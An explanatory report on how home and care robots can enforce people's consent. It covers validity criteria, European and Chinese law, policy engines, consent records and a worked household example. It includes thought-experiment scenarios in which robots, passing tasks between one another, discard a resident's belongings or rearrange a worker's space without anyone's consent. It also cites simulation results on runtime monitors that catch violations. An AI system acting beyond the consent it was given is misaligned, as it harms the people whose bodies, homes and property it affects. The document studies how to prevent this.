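# Enforcing human consent while a robot acts: policy engines, consent records and their limits

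## What consent means for a robot, and the parts of a system that enforces it

Consent is a person's free, informed and revocable agreement to a particular thing that someone else does to them, their home or their data. The issue rarely comes up with a washing machine, which does one job when its owner starts it, but a robot that plans for itself picks actions that nobody listed when the person agreed to its help. Its planner is often a large language model (software trained on text that can turn a spoken request into a sequence of steps). In consent enforcement, software compares each action with what the person agreed to while the robot works, then allows it, changes it, blocks it or asks a human. Most designs for this exist only on paper, in simulation or in software agents that have no body.

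Suppose an 82-year-old woman has told her home robot that it may help in the kitchen and bring her pills in the evening. Her daughter holds the account with the manufacturer, and a grandchild visits. A second robot handles deliveries, and a remote operator can take over the home robot when it can't do a task.

The household is invented, but some real products do have such an operator. The American company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO that does simple chores by itself. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that for harder chores, the user schedules a session in which a company employee steers the robot and sees and hears through it. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on the same robot, adds that light rings on its head change color while a human is in control, and that the owner has to admit the employee by voice or phone and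 can mark rooms the robot must not enter. These controls all belong to the owner, and in the woman's case the account holder is her daughter.

### Why agreement at setup is not enough

The scope of consent is the set of actions, places, times and recipients it covers. In *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, Haklidir (2026) gives "the robot can help me in the kitchen" as an example of consent with an unclear scope. It plausibly covers washing up, but it may or may not cover throwing out old food, which the speaker probably never considered. One of the paper's scenarios, all of which are thought experiments, starts with an instruction to "keep the house tidy". A home hub assigns the kitchen to a cleaning robot and tells it to coordinate with a delivery robot to dispose of expired items. Each step is a sensible interpretation of the one before, but the resident ends up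 losing property that few people would expect to lose when they ask for tidying.

Setup screens come from the online privacy practice of notice and choice, in which a provider discloses what it collects and then asks the person to accept. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, objects that users cannot work out what others will later do with the information, and that they accept because the terms are complex and nobody will negotiate. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, apply the objection to robots from a Canadian legal perspective, using the example of a parent who accepts the contract for a robot that helps an autistic child. The parent cannot negotiate the terms and may feel unable to refuse them because the child needs the help. The woman's daughter is in much the same position when she opens the account, except that she is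 accepting terms for an adult who can speak for herself.

Longer explanations would help less than one might hope. Berzuk and colleagues point out that a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" may not realize that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. They also cite an experiment in which a robot urged people to continue a series of menial tasks whenever they tried to quit. Almost half complied, even though they knew they could quit at any time. The argument concerns social robots, which have faces and manners and which people respond to as if they were alive, so it applies more to a talking home robot than to a delivery cart.

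Even an honest, well-informed answer about touch goes out of date. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) asked 98 people, many of them with limited mobility or disabilities, how comfortable they would be with a care robot touching each of 37 regions of the body. They rated the arms, hands and back most acceptable for practical help. The researchers used these answers only as a cautious starting point, because what people say beforehand can differ from how real pressure feels, and comfort shifts with posture, clothing and fatigue. Their robot then adjusted to spoken feedback during the contact. In a small bed-bathing trial, seven of eight participants (none with visible mobility limitations) preferred it to a version that followed a simpler rule. Comfort is not the same as consent, but a form signed when the robot is installed cannot settle how hard it may press on a later day.

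Asking permission for every action is no remedy either. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, note that an elder-care robot that sought approval for every motor movement would be a burden, and that a robot vacuum cleaner might not need permission to choose one path across the kitchen floor over another. They treat consent as something that often continues throughout an interaction, as people give, limit and withdraw it. Consent also involves several parties. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, part of a design tool for human-robot interaction, includes the institutions that deploy a robot and the bystanders it affects who never engage with it.

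### What makes consent valid

Singh lists nine criteria. The right-hand column applies them to the woman's household.

| Criterion | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Others can observe the consent, because the person communicates it | The robot treats her silence as a yes |
| Free will | Nobody coerces the person | Her daughter says it is the robot or a care home |
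| Truth | The person's beliefs are true and complete | She does not know that a remote operator may see her kitchen |
| Capacity | The person is mentally fit to decide | An infection has left her confused for a few days |
| Cognition | The person believes and intends that they are consenting | Her "yes, fine" was for the grandchild |
| Attention | The person is using their mental faculties | She answers while on the phone |
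| Statutes | The person meets formal criteria such as age | The grandchild gives permission in her place |
| Power | The party asking does not dominate the person | The manufacturer will switch off the tablet service if she refuses |
| Honesty | The party asking does not mislead the person | The robot closes its eyes while another camera keeps recording |

Singh groups these using a scheme from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Visibility and free will belong to consent as a public act. Truth, capacity, cognition and attention concern the consenter's mind, and the remaining three concern the social setting. Singh's paper is a research agenda and comes with no software. It would be hard to implement as a specification. A microphone can register that she said yes and an account can store an age, but sensors can detect hardly anything else in the table. Haklidir proposes a framework but acknowledges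 that it assumes the first consent was free and cannot detect pressure in elder care or at work. Sarathy and colleagues add that a person can revoke consent at any time and can attach conditions that must be met for it to hold.

There is a disagreement behind the criteria about whether consent is an inner choice to allow something or a communication that gives permission. Singh sees a problem with each view. An inner choice that nobody hears about cannot explain how the other party gets permission, and a theory based only on communication has trouble accounting for someone who says yes by mistake. Singh therefore adopts the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing and culpability. Wrongdoing is causing harm by acting without the true inner consent of someone whose consent was necessary, while culpability is acting without believing that the consent exists. If the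 woman nods along to the radio and the robot clears away her unfinished dinner, she has been wronged, even though the people responsible for the robot had some grounds to think she agreed. If the robot clears the plate without checking and she happens to be glad, those people are culpable but have not wronged her.

Sarathy and colleagues sort robot behavior using four kinds of consent from tort law, which deals with wrongs between people who need not have a contract with each other. Actual consent is real willingness, whether the person states it or shows it by conduct. Apparent consent is a reasonable but mistaken belief in that willingness, as when a nurse takes a new patient's arm without knowing that the patient hates being touched. Presumed consent covers someone who has not agreed but would if asked, such as a child whose arm is broken when a passer-by pushes them out of the path of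 a car. Constructive consent overrides even a spoken objection, as when a police officer keeps a driver at the scene of an accident. A kitchen robot should probably never have that power. Sarathy and colleagues leave open whether a robot should ever presume consent, or should do so only in a few behaviors designed for the purpose.

A machine can store only the communicated part of consent. A record of the woman's yes shows that the operator had grounds for believing she agreed, but it does not prove that she was willing. If she pulls the plate back, that should outweigh the record.

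In *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction*, Lintvedt (2024) reaches the harsher conclusion that valid consent to AI-driven robots may be impossible to obtain, because their intentions and capabilities are too complex to understand and people can often answer only yes or no. The objection is strong against blanket agreement to "the robot" but weaker against a request for a single act. The woman can decide whether a machine may carry a pill box from a cupboard to her chair without understanding language models, though she does need to know who might be watching through its cameras.

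### Safe, authorized, agreed

Robot designers tend to treat three questions as one: whether an action is safe, whether the person requesting it is entitled to give the robot orders, and whether the person it affects has agreed to it. Suppose the daughter, from her office, tells the robot to clear the old letters off the kitchen table. The robot can do that without hurting anyone, and the account entitles her to send commands, but the letters are her mother's, and her mother has said nothing about them. Conversely, if the mother asks the robot to lift her out of a chair with an arm built for cups and plates, she has agreed to the action, but it is still dangerous.

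The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, requires manufacturers to assess the hazards of people and robots sharing a space. As Haklidir observes, it does not require a robot to verify that those people have agreed to what it is doing. In one of the paper's scenarios, a factory worker accepts a collaborative robot at the next station. That robot signals a logistics robot, which reroutes the flow of materials and so rearranges the worker's space without notice. This may hurt nobody, and the employer may have approved both robots, but no identifiable consent authorizes the specific physical action. Haklidir calls this a consent gap. It arises before the robot moves, unlike the older idea of a responsibility gap, which concerns blame after harm has occurred.

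### Data, touch, presence and belongings

Lintvedt also complains that robotics researchers use "consent" and "informed consent" interchangeably and mostly have data in mind, although a robot's body intrudes on physical privacy too. For example, TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's assurance that it neither sells the data NEO gathers nor builds profiles from them, and that customers can opt out of helping to improve the robot. Opting out is a decision about recordings and does not settle whether the robot may take a customer's elbow, come in while she is dressing or move her mail. The no-go rooms do control where the robot goes, but they apply to whole rooms, so a robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it either, as SMARTmania points out. 1X also promises to blur people in the operator's picture, but this leaves letters on the table visible.

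The cases in Sarathy and colleagues are more instructive for physical actions, because in them a small change in circumstances alters what is acceptable. A waiter may take a plate when the customer has pushed it away or leaned back from the table, but not when the customer reaches for a fork, even if the cutlery is in the "finished" position. A janitor clearing up after visitors in a hospital room can throw out empty food containers without the patient's consent, since removing used items is the janitor's job. Throwing out the greeting card beside them might need consent, because the card is there to cheer the patient up. A robot that classed both as "objects on table" would miss this difference, and Sarathy and colleagues suspect that even asking to throw the card away could be inappropriate.

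The same applies to how a robot approaches people. People generally prefer robots to approach them from the front, but someone in the path of a car would presumably accept a shove from behind. Even a robot vacuum cleaner, which has hardly any social purpose, may map the rooms, record video and get in the way of people who do not own it.

### The parts, and one request through them

An enforcing system has six parts, in this order: a planner, a consent record, a policy engine, an enforcement point, a runtime monitor and a log. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes most of this arrangement for a single robot. It keeps enforcement outside the planner because constraints buried in a planner's prompts are hard to inspect, and hard to adapt when the robot moves to a new setting.

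At seven in the evening, the woman asks for her tablets. The planner proposes going to the kitchen, opening the cupboard, picking up the pill box, carrying it to her chair and holding it out. In the design by Qin and colleagues, each step must use a declared skill, a packaged ability that comes with a statement of its preconditions, the permissions it needs, its risk and how to undo it. An admission check rejects any skill that the system has not cleared for use.

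The consent record is a machine-readable statement of who agreed to what, when, and under which limits. Here it records the woman's agreement to have her tablets fetched in the evening. *Anumati* (2026), a protocol for software agents, shows how a system can check such a record on every request. The system looks up the caller's current record and checks whether the caller disputed or failed to understand any clause that governs the requested skill. The consenting party in this protocol is itself a program, so the checking mechanism is easier to apply to a robot than the protocol's notion of consent.

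Next the policy engine compares the proposed steps with explicit rules, which engineers write in a notation called a policy language. Qin and colleagues give the engine four possible answers: allow, modify, deny, or escalate, which means passing the decision to a human. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), also about software agents, the engine intercepts every step and keeps a short summary of the earlier ones, including, for example, whether anyone has given approval yet. The tablets, the hour and the recipient all match the record, so the engine answers "allow".

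The enforcement point carries out that answer. It sits between the planner and the motors or data links, and it has to be the only route to them. Qin and colleagues prove that in their architecture no request reaches the motors without passing both the admission check and the policy check, but they assume that the motors accept commands from nowhere else. A remote operator's direct link to the robot's arms would break that assumption, unless the engineers route the link through the enforcement point.

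Suppose a robot is halfway across a living room when a woman raises a palm and says "not yet". Sarathy and colleagues class this as a cue that withholds consent for now, which differs from a refusal because the robot may come back and ask later. The runtime monitor, software that watches an action while it happens and can intervene, must detect this cue. Qin and colleagues tested such a monitor in simulation, over 1,000 randomized trials. Methods that only filter plans beforehand stopped forbidden actions from starting about as well as the system with a monitor, but detected none of the violations that arose afterwards. The system with a monitor detected 61.3% of them, and the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2%. The detection rate largely reflects the 60% average sensitivity the researchers gave their simulated detectors, so it doesn't show how often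 a real camera would notice a raised palm.

The robot waits ten minutes, asks again, and hands over the box after a second yes. The log now contains the request, the consent record that covered it, the policy engine's decision, the pause and the second yes.

The following evening the box is empty. The planner proposes sending the delivery robot to the pharmacy for a refill. This would be helpful and probably safe, and the daughter's account could pay for it. But the consent record doesn't cover using the second robot, running the errand, or telling a pharmacy which tablets have run out. The policy engine should escalate to the woman, because her medical information would leave the house.

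## Deciding which actions need consent, from whom, and when to ask

The policy engine can refer the pharmacy errand to the woman for approval only if someone has already worked out that telling a pharmacy about her tablets needs her agreement, and that her daughter cannot agree for her. A designer can work this out in four steps: list what the robot can do, find the people each action affects, decide whether consent or some other ground justifies the action, and choose when to ask.

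### Listing the actions and the people they affect

A designer can list the skills a language model builds plans from, such as picking up, carrying, handing over, discarding, entering a room and sending a message, even though nobody can list every plan it might produce. Each entry also needs the kind of object, the place, and who receives the object or information, because the skill alone is too coarse. It needs to include side effects too. For example, a robot that carries a pill box through the living room films whoever is sitting there, and the footage leaves the house if a remote operator sees it.

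For each entry, the designer asks whose body the robot touches, whose room it enters, whose belongings it moves, and whose data it collects or passes on. For the evening tablets, that means the woman and, if the grandchild is on the sofa, the grandchild too.

The person instructing a robot may not be among the people whose consent it needs. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) observes that care robots are usually meant to benefit older adults, who do not always operate them. In private homes, families often do the setup and troubleshooting. In care homes, many functions reach residents only through staff. These groups can disagree, as when a clinician asks for detailed monitoring data but the resident would prefer strict limits on recording. The chapter is a technical review and does not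 test a way of settling such conflicts, but it gives a good reason to record the person who gave an instruction separately from the person it affects. If the software has only one "user" field, it will treat a daughter's instruction as her mother's consent.

### Consent or another ground

Some entries need no permission, such as choosing a path across the kitchen floor. Others must go ahead without permission, such as calling an ambulance when the woman is lying on the floor and does not respond. For the remaining entries, a useful test is whether a "no" would change what happens. If the robot will film the hallway whatever a visitor answers, asking for consent is a pretense, and the honest course is to tell the visitor about the camera and justify the filming in some other way.

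One action can need two justifications, because the law treats data and bodies separately. Article 6 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists six grounds for processing personal data, including consent, carrying out a contract with the person, and protecting someone's vital interests. None of them permits a robot to take hold of someone's arm. The contract ground covers only people who are party to the contract. In this household the daughter signed, so the manufacturer cannot use her contract to justify processing her mother's data.

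### What European law requires

Haklidir regards the GDPR as the most developed legal model of consent. Under Article 4(11), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative act. A person who says nothing while a robot films them has therefore not consented. Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The organization relying on a person's consent must also be able to prove that they gave it.

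Article 9 is stricter about sensitive data, including health data, which an organization may process only under one of the article's exceptions. One exception is explicit consent, and another is protecting the vital interests of a person who is physically or legally unable to consent. The pharmacy errand falls under this article because a message that links the woman's name to her tablets reveals something about her health. Haklidir notes that a care robot that has been monitoring someone's vital signs may trigger Article 9 merely by delegating a task to a second robot. Because consent is only one of the exceptions, a policy engine that checks for consent alone would block some processing that a hospital may lawfully do.

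Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The overseers are people assigned to the task, such as a nurse who watches over several robots in a care home. A nurse who can stop a robot makes it safer, but a resident may still object to something the nurse has allowed.

The EU has delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for systems that affect fundamental rights and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Papers written before the summer of 2026 usually give the old start date of August 2026.

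A robot that counts as machinery is probably exempt from Article 14, so the postponed deadline of August 2028 would not apply to its maker. Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reports that the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies only a few articles to systems that are high-risk because they belong to a Section B product, and Article 14 is not one of them. The exemption does not cover AI that is high-risk because of what people use it for, such as software that reads emotions from a face. A companion robot with that feature could therefore still come under Article 14 from December 2027.

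The move was meant to spare machine makers a second conformity assessment. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece, objects that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific duties to replace the ones removed. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add them through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In the meantime, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards voluntarily.

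Haklidir compares four EU instruments against seven things a consent system for robots would need. The fourth is the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software. "Duty" means that the instrument explicitly creates an obligation on that point, and "related" means that it has relevant provisions aimed at something else.

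| Need | AI Act | GDPR | Machinery Regulation | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the scope of consent | Related | Related | None | None |
| Tracking chains of delegation | None | None | None | Related |
| Physical irreversibility | None | None | Duty | Duty |
| Verification while the robot acts | Related | None | None | None |
| Systems of several agents | None | None | None | None |
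| Consent that weakens over time | None | Related | None | None |
| Re-consent | None | Related | None | None |

Several cells look different when one checks them against the laws. The analysis does not account for the Omnibus, so for most machinery both entries under the AI Act no longer apply. The entry for verification was already weak because it relies on post-market monitoring, in which a manufacturer tracks how its product performs after sale. Such monitoring would not stop a robot in the middle of an act that someone objects to.

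The two duties on irreversibility seem to rest on too generous a reading of the law. The Machinery Regulation deals with hazards to health and safety, but a robot can irreversibly shred a letter without endangering anyone. The liability directive applies after harm has occurred, as Haklidir acknowledges, so it may encourage manufacturers to be careful but does not oblige them to check beforehand whether an action can be undone.

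The GDPR column overstates the regulation's coverage in one entry and understates it in another. Haklidir bases the re-consent entry on the right to withdraw, but that right relies on the person to act, whereas re-consent requires the organization to ask again. The requirement that consent be specific is a better basis, since agreement to one purpose does not cover a new one. The "none" entry for delegation omits Article 26, which deals with organizations that jointly decide how to use personal data, and the duty to tell people who will receive their data. These rules cover the information that one robot passes to another, but not the physical task.

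Haklidir's main conclusion still holds. None of the four instruments requires a robot to verify that the person in front of it has agreed to what it is about to do. The law on unwanted touching is mostly national law on assault and personal injury, which the comparison does not cover. Courts developed that law with touching by people in mind.

### China's proposal on intimate contact

China may be the first to write such a requirement into a rule specifically for robots. On December 2, 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced that it would seek comments on a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. According to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, the standard would require the user's active confirmation for intimate physical interaction. Robots would also have to keep reminding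 people that they are dealing with a robot, protect privacy automatically in private settings, and have a one-touch control that turns off their emotional mode.

The comment period runs from December 3 to 9 and concerns whether to start the project. unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) notes that the ministry has not published a final standard or one that is in force. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) gives the drafting period as 18 months, so a finished text is unlikely before the middle of 2028. Three large Chinese robot makers, UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, are helping to write it. Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, reports that the ministry proposed eight other mandatory standards for humanoids at the same time, including standards on sensitive personal data and data recording.

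English-language reports say that users would have to confirm intimate contact "in advance", but that wording comes from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. The Xinhua report it draws on says only "active confirmation". A manufacturer could satisfy "in advance" with a box that the customer ticks on the day of delivery. "Active confirmation" rules out treating silence as consent but doesn't specify when the user must confirm. Neither wording defines intimate contact or makes clear who the user is when a son buys a robot that washes his father. To be safe under any later wording, a Chinese manufacturer should have the robot ask the person it is about to touch, shortly before the touch.

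### Bystanders

A visitor has no account and has signed nothing. There is some evidence on how manufacturers treat such people, but it comes from stationary cameras. Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025), in *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, gathered privacy policies from about 100 brands and closely read those of 20 makers of video doorbells and smart cameras. They checked whether each policy stated that the device records non-users, and whether it gave those people a practical way to learn about the recording or object to it. Some vendors acknowledged bystanders, but only in disclaimers that pass responsibility to the device's owner. An earlier study they cite found that only 2 of 17 manufacturers mentioned bystander privacy.

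Passing responsibility to the owner can leave nobody responsible. Amazon's Ring, for example, describes the owner as the data controller, the party that answers for the data under the GDPR, and itself as only a processor. But the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, and Liu and colleagues note that this exemption may apply when a smart speaker records guests. A guest could then find that the manufacturer disclaims responsibility and the GDPR does not bind the host.

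Courts sometimes help bystanders. In the British case *Fairhurst v. Woodard* (2021), a judge sided with a woman whose neighbor's Ring cameras captured her property and could pick up sound from up to 20 meters away. More often, according to Liu and colleagues, remedies go to customers. The US Federal Trade Commission settled with Ring in 2023 because employees had been able to watch customers' videos, but the neighbors and delivery workers in those videos had no control over the footage either.

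A robot makes consent harder to manage because its cameras move from room to room, so a guest cannot learn once where they point. The robot can hardly get informed consent from every visitor, so it is better to have it do fewer things that need consent. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend blurred or abstracted views wherever the robot doesn't need detail, stored summaries in place of raw recordings, and visible indicators of what the robot senses and who has access. For physical actions, a strict default has few drawbacks. Unless people have agreed, the robot does not touch them, follow them, or handle their bags and coats.

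Software updates should have a separate entry on the list. Liu and colleagues list as a threat a new feature that starts recording continuously or recognizing faces without asking for consent again. If a neighbor accepted a robot that could not tell people apart, her consent does not extend to the robot identifying her by name.

### Children

For *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 American adults about a social robot for the home. The researchers based its specification on five products on sale and let participants believe it was real. When the researchers described a household with a child, participants wanted complete control over the child's data and preferred the robot to ask permission for each use. The participants were imagining a child's situation, and none had lived with a robot that interrupted them this often. In a workshop study that Bell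 and colleagues cite, parents and children from six families negotiated case by case which privacy-sensitive tasks a robot might do.

The GDPR's rule on children's consent applies to online services offered directly to a child. Below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16, a parent has to authorize the consent. The rule doesn't cover a robot picking up a toddler. For the woman's grandchild, it would be reasonable to require a parent's permission for recordings and for physical contact beyond handing over a toy, and to have the robot stop when the child says "no", even if the parent has agreed. The grandmother can invite the child into her home, but that doesn't entitle her to let a manufacturer keep the footage.

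### People with dementia

Haklidir cites research describing meaningful consent as hard to obtain in dementia care. The difficulty varies with the question and the time of day. A woman in the early stages of dementia may know whether she wants tea, yet be unable to weigh up what happens to a recording of her bedroom. A designer can therefore ask small, concrete questions about things happening now. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend short prompts, clear confirmation phrases and simple, repeatable cues for older people with cognitive or sensory impairments. They also warn that noise in private homes makes speech recognition less reliable, so a robot should not treat an unclear murmur as a yes.

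Judging whether somebody is fit to decide is a job for people with the training or legal authority to do it, not for the robot. Paying for the account does not give the daughter that authority. If somebody else does decide for the woman, the record should name that person and list the matters they may decide. Someone should also ask her about the larger questions, such as whether a machine may ever wash her, while she can still answer them, but her earlier answers should not be used to overrule what she wants later. If she once agreed to be helped with washing and now pushes the arm away, the robot should stop and leave the matter to a human carer, who can find out whether she is frightened, cold or not in the mood.

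### Workers who cannot refuse

Haklidir also cites factory research describing an "illusion of informed consent", in which workers formally agree to share their space with collaborative robots without understanding the implications. In the factory scenario from the previous section, where a logistics robot is about to rearrange a worker's space, Haklidir's proposed framework notifies the worker and waits for an acknowledgment. This is better than moving the shelves unannounced, but an acknowledgment shows only that the message arrived. A worker who would lose the shift by refusing has not freely agreed.

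In such a workplace, it is more honest to justify the robot's ordinary movements by, for example, a safety assessment and an agreement that the workers negotiate collectively than by individual consent. Individual consent still has a place where the employer can guarantee that workers will be no worse off for refusing, for example when deciding whether the robot may touch a worker to correct their posture.

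The same problem can arise in a private house. Suppose an agency sends a paid carer to the woman every morning. The carer cannot realistically refuse to work near the robot, so her consent to being filmed would mean little. The household should tell the carer about the cameras, keep no recordings of her, and have the robot stay out of her way unless she asks for its help.

### Choosing when to ask

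A designer can have the robot ask for consent at setup, ask before each act, get standing permission for a recurring act, or infer consent from what a person does. Most households will need a mix of these.

Setup is a good time to ask about matters that rarely change, such as which rooms are off limits and whom to phone in an emergency. However, people answer before they understand what the robot is. About half of the participants in the interviews by Bell and colleagues had never come across the term "social robot", and most explained it by comparison with products such as Alexa or ChatGPT. Someone who imagines a smart speaker will probably not consider whether the robot may open the wardrobe. Participants also expected the US health privacy law HIPAA to protect what a robot learned in medical use, which it currently does not, so consent given at setup can rest on false beliefs about the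 law as well as the robot.

A person asked just before the act has the best information, since they can see the object and the arm, but the question interrupts them. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues advise designers to limit unnecessary prompts to reduce the mental load on older users, and they warn that staff may disable even a system that works well if its alerts disrupt their work. This advice conflicts with what Bell's participants wanted for children's data. Designers can probably satisfy both by having the robot ask only in the few cases where the answer is in doubt or a mistake would be serious. Someone who answers twenty questions a day is likely to stop listening, and a yes given without attention fails one of Singh's criteria for valid consent.

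The designer can measure whether this is happening in a particular home. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose judging care robots partly by false alarms per day and by the workload they create for staff, and the designer could add the number of consent prompts to those measures. Logging how quickly people answer and how often they refuse would also help. If the woman has accepted the same prompt 200 times, each time within a second, either the prompt is unnecessary or she has stopped paying attention to it, and asking her about it would show which.

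A standing permission covers an act that recurs within stated limits, such as bringing the tablets every evening. It saves the woman from being asked each time, but it needs an end date or an event that reopens the question, such as a new prescription. Haklidir's framework classes moving a cup as reversible, giving non-critical medication as partially reversible, and discarding items or physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible. It requires direct consent each time for any irreversible act, so a standing permission would not cover one.

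This rule is sensible for discarding things but seems too blunt for touch. A woman who takes the robot's arm whenever she gets up would have to answer a question each time, possibly while losing her balance. A workable arrangement is for her to agree in a calm moment that the robot may steady her elbow, and to decide whether it should announce itself. The robot should then approach slowly enough for her to wave it off. Some people will want a warning before every touch, and others may find one startling or patronizing. For washing or dressing, the robot should ask at the start of each session, and again before it moves to a part of the body that she has not mentioned.

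Inferred consent covers two practices that designers should keep apart. In one, the robot reads what a person is doing, as when the woman holds out her cup for more tea. She is communicating, and a spoken question would add nothing. In the other, the robot predicts from her habits that she would agree if it asked. Haklidir calls this the consent inference problem: if a robot works out someone's goals and acts on them unasked, it is unclear whether the person has consented to anything. For personal data, the GDPR nearly settles the question, because consent requires an affirmative act by the person and a prediction is not one. For physical acts, the robot can reasonably use predictions to choose what to offer and when. If the woman usually drinks tea at four, the robot can offer it at four. But even if she has thrown away every supermarket leaflet for a year, the robot should not throw away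 the next one without asking, because someone may have written a phone number on the back.

Gestures need similar caution. The robot can act on one if a misreading would do little harm and the person can easily correct it. If the robot clears a plate too early, it can put the plate back, but it can't return food it has already scraped into the bin.

### The list for one household

The table below applies the four steps to the woman's home, with the morning carer added. Another household could reasonably fill in some rows differently.

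| Action | Whom it affects | Ground | When to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a path across the kitchen | Anyone in the way | No consent needed; safety rules apply | Never |
| Bring the tablets every evening | The woman | Her standing permission | Once, and again when the prescription changes; she can decline at each handover |
| Clear her plate | The woman | Her word or a clear gesture | At that moment |
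| Steady her by the elbow | The woman | Her consent | In a calm moment beforehand; the robot stops if she pulls away |
| Throw out expired food | The woman | Her consent | Before each clear-out, with a list of the items |
| Move the letters because the daughter said so | The woman | Her consent; the daughter's order is not enough | Before the act |
| Order a refill through the delivery robot | The woman | Her explicit consent, since the order contains health data | Before the first errand, and again if the pharmacy or the tablets change |
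| Let a remote operator look through the cameras | The woman and anyone in the room | Her consent; visitors need notice and a chance to leave the picture | Before each session |
| Keep a recording of the grandchild | The grandchild | A parent's permission and no objection from the child | Before each recording |
| Film the carer while moving around | The carer | Not consent, since she cannot easily refuse | Tell her when she arrives; keep no footage |
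| Call an ambulance when the woman does not respond | The woman | Her vital interests | Do not wait for an answer; choose the contacts at setup |

The refill row is the most debatable. A woman who has used the same pharmacy for thirty years may find even one question about a refill silly and would happily give standing permission. Another who has just started a drug for a condition she hasn't told her daughter about might want the robot to ask every time and to keep the order out of the app on her daughter's phone.

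Each row also needs a default for when nobody answers. In a care home, staff are usually on site and follow set procedures for passing a problem on. In a private home, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note, there may be long gaps between visits, so if the woman does not hear a question, the robot may have nobody else to ask. For most rows, no answer should count as no, so the letters stay on the table and the old yogurt stays in the fridge. The tablets are harder, because a missed dose can do harm and the robot must not force one on her. It can offer them again later. The woman should decide whether the robot may then tell her daughter that she has not taken them, and she should be asked before the first missed dose.

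## Writing a consent record that a machine can check

Before the robot can act on a row of the household table, software has to store the woman's answer in a form that it can compare with a proposed action. Haklidir proposes a consent tuple, a fixed list of six entries:

C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩

H is the person who consents, and A is the set of permitted action types. S is the set of places, which can be rooms, zones or regions of the body. T is a time window, and E lists the actions the person has explicitly excluded. P is 1 if the permission may be passed on to another robot and 0 if it may not. It defaults to 0, by analogy with the GDPR's rule that organizations should use no more data than they need. Haklidir calls the notation conceptual scaffolding and has not implemented it.

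### What fails when an entry is missing

A consent record must name the person who consented, or a daughter's yes can pass for her mother's. It must list the permitted actions, or help "in the kitchen" includes the stove as well as the sink. If the mother agrees to be steadied by the elbow, the record must specify that body region, or the robot could take her by the waist. The record also needs an end date, because a yes she gave after a fall in March should not still count in December, when she walks well again.

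Exclusions are useful even though the policy engine can refuse anything that is not on the list of permitted actions. Permitted actions are usually categories, and an exclusion can remove part of one. "Clear the table" covers both plates and letters, for example, and an exclusion can take out the letters. Exclusions also record what the person has already refused. The robot may reasonably ask the woman about something she has never mentioned, but it would be pestering her if it asked every week to open her mail after she had said it must not.

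The tuple is too coarse for some ordinary agreements:

- It has one entry for the person, but when a parent agrees that the robot may pick up a toddler, the person who consents and the person it touches are different.
- It has a single time interval, which cannot express "every evening until the end of February".
- It lists actions and places separately. A record that permits carrying and wiping, in the kitchen and the bedroom, therefore permits wiping in the bedroom. Haklidir avoids this in a later formula by treating scope as combinations of action, place and time, and a designer should store the combinations from the start.
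- P is a single yes or no, so the woman cannot accept the delivery robot and refuse the remote operator.

It also has no entry for objects or for who receives them.

### The existing formats

Privacy engineers have written machine-readable consent records for years, but those records cover personal data. Kantara Initiative's *Consent Receipt Specification* (2018) defined a receipt as a record of the authority that a person gives an organization to process their data. People could read the receipt, and software could store it as JSON, a common text format for structured data. The specification is now mainly of historical interest because ISO, the international standards body, built on it in *Privacy technologies — Consent record information structure* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC TS 27560.

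Pandit, Lindquist and Krog (2024), two of whom helped write the specification, explain how it works in *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA*. A notice is what the person sees or hears before answering, a record is what the organization keeps, and a receipt is a full or partial copy of the record that the organization gives to the person. The record has four sections. The header identifies it, and the processing section covers purposes, data, storage, recipients and how to withdraw. The other two list the parties and the events, such as when someone gave or withdrew consent. A receipt needs only an identifier and a version number, so a manufacturer could comply with the specification and still tell the woman almost nothing. She should get a copy of the whole record.

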